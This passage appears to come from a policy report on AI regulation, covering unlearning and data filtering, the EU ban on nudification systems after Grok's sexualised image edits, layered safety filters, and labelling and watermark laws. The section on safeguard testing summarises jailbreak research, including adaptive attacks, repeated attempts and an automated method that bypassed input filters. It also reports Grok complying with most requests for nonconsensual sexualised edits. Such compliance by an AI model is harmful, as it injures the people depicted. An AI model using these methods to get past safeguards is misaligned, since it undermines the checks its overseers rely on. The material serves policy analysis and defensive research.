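O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Two other groups filtered toxic or harmful text out of training data and found that models trained on the remaining text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from few documents, and fails for tendencies because a model can show them without knowing anything specific. Hacking doesn't fit neatly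 into either category because it involves precise knowledge, as biology does, but can also arise from general material, as a tendency can. Moonshot's result suggests that the general material matters a great deal.

Training data may not show the purpose of an action either. Defenders, such as the organisations that used Mythos 5, look for the same flaws as attackers, so removing examples of that work makes a model less useful to both. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. Its cuts presumably made its model somewhat worse at helping with those checks too.

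Broad skills are also harder to test for. Deeb and Roger's method depends on facts that are independent of one another, and they acknowledge that it does not work for abilities such as coding. Training a model on some programming tasks makes it better at others, so if a model improved after retraining, nobody could tell whether it had recovered a hidden skill or learned a new one. A regulator could still measure how much retraining a model needed to reach a certain score, but that would not show whether the ability had been absent beforehand.

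#### What removal costs

With unlearning, the damage to other abilities depends largely on how aggressively the developer applies it. Deeb and Roger got low scores on the forbidden facts while keeping the loss in general performance within 5%, but this only hid the facts. Accepting more damage did not reliably remove them, so a drop in general performance is not evidence that unlearning has worked.

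Data filtering has had smaller side effects in the published tests. O'Brien and colleagues found none outside biology, although they caution that removing so many documents may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, and no worse at other sciences or the humanities. The models also kept answering medical questions, often wrongly, and one answer said that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. A developer that leaves out a subject still needs refusal training or a warning, because the model may answer questions about that subject without indicating that it lacks the knowledge.

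Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed well at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Any loss of general skill was therefore small, but the reduction in hacking ability was also small. Reducing hacking ability further would probably reduce general skill more, because the developer would have to start removing training material that also teaches ordinary programming.

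The largest drawback of filtering is that it has to be done before training. Screening takes few resources if the developer already knows what to leave out, but if a court or regulator identifies the material afterwards, the developer has to repeat all of pre-training. Filtering is therefore practical for a subject that a law names in advance, such as the production of biological weapons, but much less so for erasure requests, which arrive one at a time and concern people the developer could not have identified beforehand.

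## Laws that require forbidden output to be blocked, and how well filters do it

A developer that cannot remove an ability from a model can still try to stop people from misusing it. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has required this for AI systems that could make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The rule permits the general ability to make realistic pictures but bans systems whose safeguards are not good enough. How strict the rule is therefore depends on how well refusal training and filters can work.

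### Grok's image editing in January 2026

The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After Grok gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, users created and shared an "avalanche" of sexualised fake images of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026: *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) puts the number of nude images in the thousands, including some of minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a wider definition that included people in underwear or swimwear. It estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

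X first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, although anyone could still use Grok's separate app and website. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in countries where they were illegal.

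Reuters tested Grok after these announcements. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, but the samples are too small to be strong evidence of improvement. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or very similar requests, so better safeguards were already available.

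Regulators opened investigations into X almost immediately, according to Seck and Maier, but had to rely on general laws about online platforms and data protection. No EU law specifically prohibited nudification, the use of AI to undress people in pictures (Euronews, 2026).

### What the EU ban covers

Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The person must consent to the generation or manipulation itself, so consent to a photograph does not extend to an altered version of it.

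Under the preamble's narrow definitions, "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the setting, so a convincing nude of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. Intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so a realistic picture of an adult colleague in a bikini usually falls outside the ban, as would many of the images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate. Changing the background or contrast of an existing intimate picture doesn't count as manipulation unless the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity.

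Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and takes its definition from a 2011 directive. It has no exception for consent, but it has one for cases in which national law recognises a "without right" defence. That defence can protect police investigations and people who test whether a system complies with the ban. Without it, testers might commit an offence whenever a safeguard failed.

Both points apply to providers, which put a system on the market or into service, and to deployers, which use one. Under paragraph 1a, a deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency does not break it if its image tool exposes someone's body by accident, and the agency may use a poorly protected tool for lawful work. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a photograph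 of his neighbour is subject to criminal law rather than this ban.

#### When a general-purpose system breaks the ban

One of the two ways a provider can break the ban is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as a website advertised as a tool for undressing strangers in photographs. Such a system is banned even if it has filters. Recital 12, a preamble paragraph that explains the ban, requires a provider of consensual nude editing to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent.

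The other way applies to systems with a different purpose, such as a photo editor that lets customers try on clothes. The provider of such a system breaks the ban only if all of these conditions hold:

- the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works;
- getting that outcome does not require "significant technical modification";
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that would reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

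Since the Grok scandal, a company whose image editor can draw realistic bodies could hardly argue that misuse was unforeseeable. The word "reproducible" suggests that other people must be able to repeat the result, so one accidental image would probably not be enough. The regulation does not set a minimum success rate, but a prompt that works one time in twenty might be enough, because anyone can try it twenty times.

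Rewording a request is plainly not a technical modification of the system, while retraining a model's weights on pornography probably is. A small add-on file that one skilled person has trained and thousands of others can install with a few clicks is harder to classify, because the text does not specify whether the maker's effort counts or the user's.

The last condition is the hardest to interpret. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which resembles a duty to achieve a result. But under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider could therefore let some forbidden images through and still comply. A recital cannot override an article, so a victim's lawyer could argue that "reliably"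 requires more. A court is unlikely to read it as "always", though, because no known safeguard would then suffice and the ban would cover almost every capable image generator. The same recital rules out that result by stating that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images.

"Demonstrably" may turn out to be the most useful word in the recital, because it implies that a provider needs evidence, such as test results, and not just a list of installed safeguards. The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, limits on use, detection of abuse, and a way for people to report images.

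Providers of open-source models must also have reasonable and adequate safeguards when they publish a model, and those safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them that involve no significant modification. If people later get past the safeguards, recital 12 requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, and it names open-source releases as an example. A hosted provider can change its filters the same day, whereas a developer that has published its weights can fix only the next version. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules extended to the misuse of open-weight models and to gateway sites, which place links to nudification tools beside a named person's biography or portrait. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on such sites.

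### From "effective" to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards

Spain proposed a ban in the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate EU laws. The Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records how governments reacted that February. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law, and Finland opposed anything that could delay the rest of the package, including new prohibitions.

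The European Parliament adopted its own version in March. It would have banned any AI system that made such images without consent, except those with "effective safety measures", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026) says the exemption covered both developers and users who had put such measures in place. The Council and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. By then the test had become "reasonable safety measures", as summarised in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The final text used both "reasonable" and "adequate", and added the conditions about foreseeable outcomes and technical modification. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions,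 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

The change moved the ban closer to an effort duty, although "reliably prevent" keeps part of the stricter standard.

Some critics still thought it went too far. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups and Amnesty International, argued that providers should not be liable just because someone can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system. It also warned that a broad ban would encourage companies to filter too much, harming sex workers, consenting adults and access to sexual health information. It accepted that the distinction between systems made for abuse and systems open to abuse mattered in theory, but was cautious about how it would work.

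Supporters of the ban mostly defended it by describing the worst tools. In Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools*, Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens, said she did not see "a single legitimate use case" for nudifiers. That answers an objection to banning dedicated undressing sites, but EDRi's main point was a different one. The regulation contains a better reply. A provider with adequate safeguards is not liable for every jailbreak, and the preamble protects medical images, clothing try-on tools and art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity.

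EDRi's concern about excessive filtering is harder to dismiss. A provider can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for blocking too little, but the ban contains no penalty for blocking too much. A filter can learn to recognise nudity, but a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to an edit. The easiest way to comply is therefore to refuse all sexual edits of real people, including lawful ones.

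### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect, according to an audit by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

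The auditors uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without charging, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a checkbox where users confirmed they had consent, which falls well short of the reliable way to demonstrate consent that recital 12 requires. The woman did not exist, so these images probably broke no rule, but the sites could not tell her from a real person. Shultz said that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

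This is a failure to apply the law and provides no evidence about how well filters work, because these sites barely tried to filter anything. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and several national authorities were not ready. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported earlier in 2026 that only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority, and that even those eight had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework, according to The Brussels Times. The Austrian Greens pointed out that Austria still had no responsible authority on the first day of the ban (Grüne, 2026).

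The European Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This may achieve more than another filter would, because a site designed for abuse has no reason to install a filter but does need the visitors these companies send. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027, could settle how regulators will test whether a safeguard prevents misuse "reliably".

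### British and American approaches

The United Kingdom has made it a crime to make or supply tools that generate purported intimate images. The new offences are in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance on them for police. Parliament had already made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to.

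The British approach suits dedicated nudification services, whose operators know what they are selling. Police can investigate a suspect under it, whereas the EU ban has a regulator test the product. The EU ban is better suited to a company that has a general image editor with mediocre filters, because criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that would make an offence of the British kind difficult to use against such a company.

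Minnesota's Senate File 1119, as introduced in 2025, is one of the strictest American state texts. It forbade anyone who controls a website, app or program to let users nudify images with it, with a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The introduced text had no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable and adequate" clause, so providers had to prevent the outcome regardless of what precautions they took. A general image service with very good filters could still have owed a large sum for the few images that got through.

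The United States and the United Kingdom also require platforms to remove, within 48 hours, intimate images published without consent. Shultz and colleagues note that EU law has no such fixed deadline. The deadline applies regardless of which model made the image or where the model ran. But it takes effect only once the image is public, and often only after the victim has found it.

### How the layers work

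A provider that hosts a model can check a request several times. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour and asks an image service to remove her clothes. An input filter examines the words and the photograph before the model receives them. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples to give each request a score, such as 0.93 for "very likely forbidden". The provider chooses a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more lawful ones.

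If the request passes, refusal training may still prevent a harmful answer. The developer shows the model forbidden requests paired with refusals and rewards it for refusing. The ability to produce the forbidden output remains in the weights, so an unusual request can bring it out. In many image services, a language model reads the request and passes instructions to a separate image generator. The language model can refuse, but the generator may draw whatever it receives.

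An output filter then examines the finished picture before the user sees it, which catches forbidden images produced by innocent-looking requests. With text, the filter can check an answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. A provider can also monitor accounts and suspend users who repeatedly trigger the filters. All these layers except refusal training depend on the provider running the service.

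Using several filters helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 1% of forbidden requests would together miss only one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice, the same way of disguising a request often gets past both. In the worst case, the second filter catches no forbidden requests that the first missed, but still blocks some lawful requests that the first would have let through.

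### What a 99% filter does to 10 million requests

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are forbidden. A filter that catches 99% of these stops 9,900 and lets 100 through. If it also blocks 1% of the other 9,990,000 requests, it stops 99,900 lawful ones. Only about 9% of the 109,800 blocked requests are then forbidden.

The filter makes so many mistakes because there are 999 lawful requests for every forbidden one. Even a small error rate among the lawful requests can therefore produce more wrong blocks than correct ones. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would block another 90 forbidden images but would not reduce the number of lawful requests blocked. The table keeps the catch rate at 99% and changes only the share of lawful requests that the filter wrongly blocks.

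| Lawful requests wrongly blocked | Number of lawful requests blocked | Share of all blocked requests that were forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 9% |
| 0.38% | 37,962 | 21% |
| 0.05% | 4,995 | 66% |

A person whose request fails can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden image. A provider that judges each request separately would not notice the repeated attempts, but one that monitors accounts could suspend the user long before the hundredth.

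The consequences of a filter's failures depend heavily on the legal duty. Under Minnesota's 2025 text, 100 forbidden images could have cost up to $50 million. Under the EU ban, a provider whose system produced the same 100 images might still be considered to have adequate safeguards if it could show that its filters were among the best available and that it acted on reports.

### How often safeguards fail in tests

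The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has examined. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measured how long expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak. For safeguards against biological misuse, this took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This roughly fortyfold increase covers only one subject and two models. The progress was not general, as AISI also found that protection varied widely between companies and between kinds of request.

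The time it takes to find a jailbreak is an imperfect measure of how well a filter works, because only the first attacker has to spend it. If an expert takes seven hours to find a jailbreak and publishes it, other people may need only minutes to use it. The protection then depends on how quickly the provider notices and responds. That is a good reason for the EU's duty to correct observed and reported misuse, since a rule that only required prevention would not cover the provider's response.

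Much of the improvement has come from better filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested filters on both requests and answers, using 10,000 model-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed by about 24%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got past the filters on all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and needed far less computing power. The lower rows of the table use the 0.38% and 0.05% rates to show how such an improvement would affect lawful users.

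Tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to overstate how well a safeguard works, because real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In a 2025 study by the research organisation FAR.AI, a layered set of filters stopped every standard attack on a collection of dangerous questions, but 71% of attacks succeeded once the researchers tailored them to the layered design. A regulator should therefore ask who tested a provider's safeguards and whether the testers could change their approach after an attack failed.

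Attacks may also require less skilled labour than before. In February 2026, AISI researchers described an automated method that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's filters and got past the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. Earlier successful attacks on such filters had depended on people. The method triggered a great many blocks before it succeeded, and the researchers concluded that providers should check for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judge each request individually.

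Claude Fable 5 fits this mixed picture, since its filters withstood long outside testing but not Amazon's researchers.

Most of these tests concern written answers about weapons or hacking, so their failure rates do not apply directly to intimate images. Images are easier to filter in some ways, because a nude picture is easier to recognise than a dangerous chemistry answer disguised as harmless text, and many people who misuse image tools have no special skill. But a single image can do its full harm to the person it depicts, while someone planning a biological attack would need many correct answers and much else. An image service also cannot tell from a picture whether the person consented, so it can either block nearly all sexual edits of real people or accept some risk of abuse to allow the consensual ones.

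## Laws that require AI output to carry a label

The European Union, California, China, India and South Korea have all introduced labelling laws for AI output since 2024, and each places most of the duties on the companies that generate the content. The laws differ on whether the label must be visible to people, how hard it must be to remove, and how far they allow for techniques that do not yet work well.

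### The EU's duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Software must be able to read the mark, but people need not be able to notice it.

The article also requires the provider's technique to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Broadly, a reliable technique identifies AI output accurately, a robust one works under varied conditions, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). An effective technique gives results that people can understand.

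The feasibility clause applies only to these four qualities. A provider could use it to explain why its watermark does not survive heavy editing, but not to justify leaving its output unmarked. Providers must therefore mark their output, but their duty regarding the mark's quality is closer to a duty to make an effort.

Article 50(2) exempts AI that helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied, so a spelling corrector does not have to mark every sentence it fixes. It also exempts systems that the law authorises to detect or prosecute crime.

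The duty began on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which also introduced the ban on nudification systems, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market. The European Parliament and Council intended the delay to let companies adapt without disrupting the market. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the nudification ban.

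A separate duty to add visible labels applies to organisations that use AI. They must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Purely personal use is exempt here too, so if someone makes a deepfake at home and posts it, the AI Act requires only the provider's hidden label.

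### The EU's Code of Practice

The Act does not name a marking technique. Independent experts suggested some in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published on 10 June. Companies can choose whether to sign it. For images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata, signatories agree to add at least two marks:

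- a digitally signed record in the file's metadata, which indicates that AI generated or manipulated the content and lets software notice if anyone has altered the record;
- an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which is meant to remain if the metadata is lost.

The Code calls for two marks because its drafters concluded that, in most cases, no single technique achieves all four of the qualities in Article 50(2). IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, goes further and considers that no technical solution currently achieves all four. If that is right, providers can comply with Article 50(2) only because of its feasibility clause. IPTC also points out that C2PA, an industry standard, is the only existing technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code does not name it.

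The protection is weakest for text. Words copied out of a chatbot cannot carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone, and it requires one only for texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A signatory's system could write thousands of short fake product reviews without marking any of them. Longer texts need a watermark, but the Code acknowledges that it may be less reliable in them than in very long texts.

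One layer is also enough for a system built into a physical product that keeps the system's output from leaving it. Signatories must normally protect the secret keys used to sign metadata, but they are exempt where the setting makes that impossible, such as when the system runs on a user's own computer. A user who extracted such a key could attach a valid signature to a false record.

Signatories must also provide a tool that detects their own marks, in most cases free of charge. Someone checking a suspicious picture may currently have to try one company's tool after another. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a readable signpost in the file that shows which detector to use. Signatories may restrict the detection of text watermarks to vetted users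 such as journalists, researchers and schools, because the results can mislead. An employer checking a job application may then have no access to these detectors.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI, the developer of Grok, is not on the published list.

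Signing the Code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, because the European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to meet the duty, whereas companies that use other methods must persuade national authorities that those methods are good enough. But under Regulation 2026/1744, a signatory is not presumed to have obeyed the law. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a signatory may rely on its own documented tests, which authorities can review. That review will be important because a company that designs its own test can choose which kinds of editing its watermark has to survive.

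Official guidance came late. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began, and the approved guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

### California's original act

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A second law, AB 853, later postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The original *AI Transparency Act* (California Business and Professions Code, 2024) covered companies whose publicly accessible generative systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It applied to images, video and audio, but not to text.

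A provider had to offer users a visible label, which they could decline. It also had to put a hidden disclosure in everything its system created, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Both had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

On its face, this standard is stricter than the EU's "robust", since a mark can work well under varied conditions without being permanent, but the feasibility clause brings the two closer together. The act does not specify whether removal must be difficult for an ordinary user or for a specialist with removal software.

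Providers also had to offer a free detection tool that anyone could use by uploading a file or pasting a link. The tool had to report any information it found about the system that made the content, without revealing personal information about the user. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A provider that ignored the act for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is little for a large AI company. The act also placed duties on companies that license models to others, and AB 853 added duties for sites that host models for download.

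In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led work on the provider half of the EU Code described the European and Californian rules as aligned. This is fair for pictures and recordings, where both laws require a hidden mark and a way to detect it, but not for text, which California does not require to be marked.

### What SB 1000 changed

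The original act was in operation for only 59 days before California rewrote it through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately, according to the bill record published by CalMatters (2026). The bill's findings describe AI provenance technology as "still developing" and conclude that legislation should be adaptable and not tied to one technology.

The new law keeps the hidden disclosure but no longer requires providers to offer a visible one. The legislature was concerned that the two might conflict and make people trust both less. Dropping the visible label avoids that conflict, but people may now need software to find out that AI made a picture.

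SB 1000 also removes the threshold of a million users, so the act now applies to a small company with a public image generator. The hidden disclosure must appear in content a system alters as well as content it creates, and must indicate whether the content was created or altered. Minor changes, such as cropping, resizing or adjusting the brightness, do not count as alterations.

SB 1000's most important change for feasibility is that the feasibility clause now comes first and covers the whole duty to include a hidden disclosure. In the original act, a provider had to include one in any case, and the feasibility clauses limited only what information it carried and how durable it was. Under SB 1000, a provider must include a disclosure that meets all the criteria "to the extent it is technically feasible". One criterion is that the disclosure is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove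 or tamper with".

A provider might argue that if no mark can be that durable, it does not have to add one. The better reading is that "to the extent" requires the most durable mark the provider can achieve, since the legislature was trying to encourage marking. But the original wording made that reading much harder to defend. A short sentence requiring a weaker mark where a permanent one is impossible would have settled the question.

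The detection tool is now called a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool reads a particular provider's marks and cannot recognise AI content in general. A provider may also direct users to a suitable tool run by another company.

Television, films and streaming have lost the exemption they had under the original act, but video games without user-generated content keep theirs. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people are exempt until 2029, and a provider that falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 a day. The ordinary penalty is still $5,000. SB 1000 also ended lawsuits filed before it took effect if they concerned conduct the new version allows, such as failing to offer a visible label.

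### China, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to add a visible or audible label to content that might mislead the public, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the provider and includes a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

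Under Article 9, a provider may omit the visible label, but not the hidden one, if a user asks. A film studio, for instance, might not want a caption across footage that it plans to edit. The provider must first make the user's labelling duties clear in the user agreement, and must keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. The user then becomes responsible for the visible label, and must declare and label the content when publishing it online.

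India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic audio or images must label them prominently and, to the extent technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The government's 2025 draft would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture. The final rules dropped that minimum, which gives designers more freedom but leaves inspectors no fixed size to check. Routine editing in good faith is exempt.

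South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, focuses less on durability. Businesses must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must indicate that AI produced the output. Realistic fake sounds, images or video must carry a notice that users can clearly recognise, although artistic works may carry a less intrusive one. For other output, a company may use a machine-readable mark if it also informs the user. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

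| Law | Required mark | Durability standard | Feasibility clause | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable mark on audio, images, video and text | Robust and reliable | Covers the quality of the mark, not the duty to add one | Standard editing; small changes to a user's material; authorised work against crime | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
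| California, original act | Hidden mark on images, video and audio; optional visible label | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Covers durability and the information in the hidden mark | Systems with up to a million monthly users; games, television and films | 2 August 2026, until SB 1000 replaced it |
| California, after SB 1000 | Hidden mark on images, video and audio | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with | Covers the whole duty | Minor changes; some video games; assistive technology until 2029 | 30 September 2026 |
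| China's labelling measures | Visible or audible label, and hidden metadata | None set | None | Visible label may be left off at a user's request | 1 September 2025 |
| India's amended rules | Prominent label, and metadata with an identifier | Permanent metadata | Covers the metadata | Routine editing in good faith | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice that AI produced the output | None set | None | Less intrusive notices for art; internal business use | 22 January 2026 |

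### Who may remove a mark

All five jurisdictions require companies that generate content to mark it, but they place far fewer restrictions on people who want to remove the mark. China has the broadest prohibition, which bars anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or providing others with tools to do so. India's rules forbid the services they cover from enabling users to remove or suppress labels and metadata. South Korea's act contains no comparable ban.

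Article 50 does not forbid removal either, but the Code partly restricts it, though only for companies that sign. Signatories agree to preserve existing metadata, as far as technically feasible, when someone feeds a marked file into their systems. They must prohibit deliberate removal in their terms of use and must not sell or promote tools meant to defeat the marks. Open-source systems need only a note in the documentation recommending that users leave the metadata alone. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that signatories cannot guarantee that their customers will comply.

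California concentrates on online platforms. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in the content they distribute and show users what they find. To the extent technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip this data. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a further law signed on 30 September extends this to files that people download from a platform, but confirms that platforms can ignore data that does not follow or work with a widely adopted standard.

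A platform that deletes metadata whenever it compresses a photograph would have to change its software. Someone who deletes a photograph's metadata before uploading it would not break this rule. Earlier versions of AB 853 would also have banned tools designed mainly to remove hidden disclosures, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), but legislators dropped that ban before the bill passed.

### What a missing mark means

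California's law comes closest to assuming that an unmarked file is authentic, though none of these laws states this. The findings in SB 1000 describe a system in which consumers can verify "whether or not" generative AI made or modified something. A mark can be evidence that AI was used, but its absence doesn't rule AI out, because the provider may have ignored the law, someone may have removed the mark, or the tool may be unable to read that system's marks.

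China's measures deal with this problem more directly by requiring platforms to use three levels of warning. A platform must label content as AI-generated if it finds hidden metadata that confirms this, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no such metadata but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds neither but detects other signs of AI. The third level allows for the possibility that unmarked content may be synthetic, but it depends on detection software that makes mistakes. The EU Code's drafters considered such software too immature to meet the Act's requirements and made it optional.

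California will also try marking genuine recordings. Manufacturers of cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must, as far as technically feasible, offer a hidden disclosure that identifies the device and the time of recording, and embed disclosures by default. A newspaper could then ask for evidence that a photograph came from a camera instead of looking for evidence that it came from AI. But photographs from older cameras will not have this record, so a missing record will not show that a picture is fake.

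## How labels are embedded and how often they survive

Providers can label AI output with signed metadata attached to the file, or with a watermark in the picture, sound or text itself. Signed metadata carries the most detail but often disappears when someone uploads or saves the file. The best image watermarks survive nearly all ordinary editing, but researchers have removed or forged many others. Text watermarks are the least durable, because rewriting a passage replaces the words that carry the mark.

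### Signed metadata

The main standard is *Content Credentials*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When an image service that follows the standard creates a picture, its software writes a record stating, for example, which program made the picture and whether AI was involved. The software adds a hash, a short code calculated from the picture that would be different if anyone altered it. It then signs the record with the company's secret key and usually stores the result, called a manifest, inside the file.

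Anyone who receives the file can check it with suitable software. The software confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list. It then recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

A valid record shows who signed it and that the file has not changed since, but its statements may still be false. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, describes how a forger could use a stolen signing certificate to present an AI picture as a photograph. Cameras are more exposed to this than data centres, because an attacker may own the device that holds the key. The study concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot produce high-confidence records unless it keeps its key in protected hardware.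 California's requirement for new cameras from 2028 will therefore achieve more if manufacturers build in that protection.

Older kinds of metadata, such as the date and camera settings in an ordinary photograph, are unsigned, and anyone can edit them. Young and colleagues warn that laws requiring platforms to display any provenance data in a widely adopted format could lead platforms to show falsified dates.

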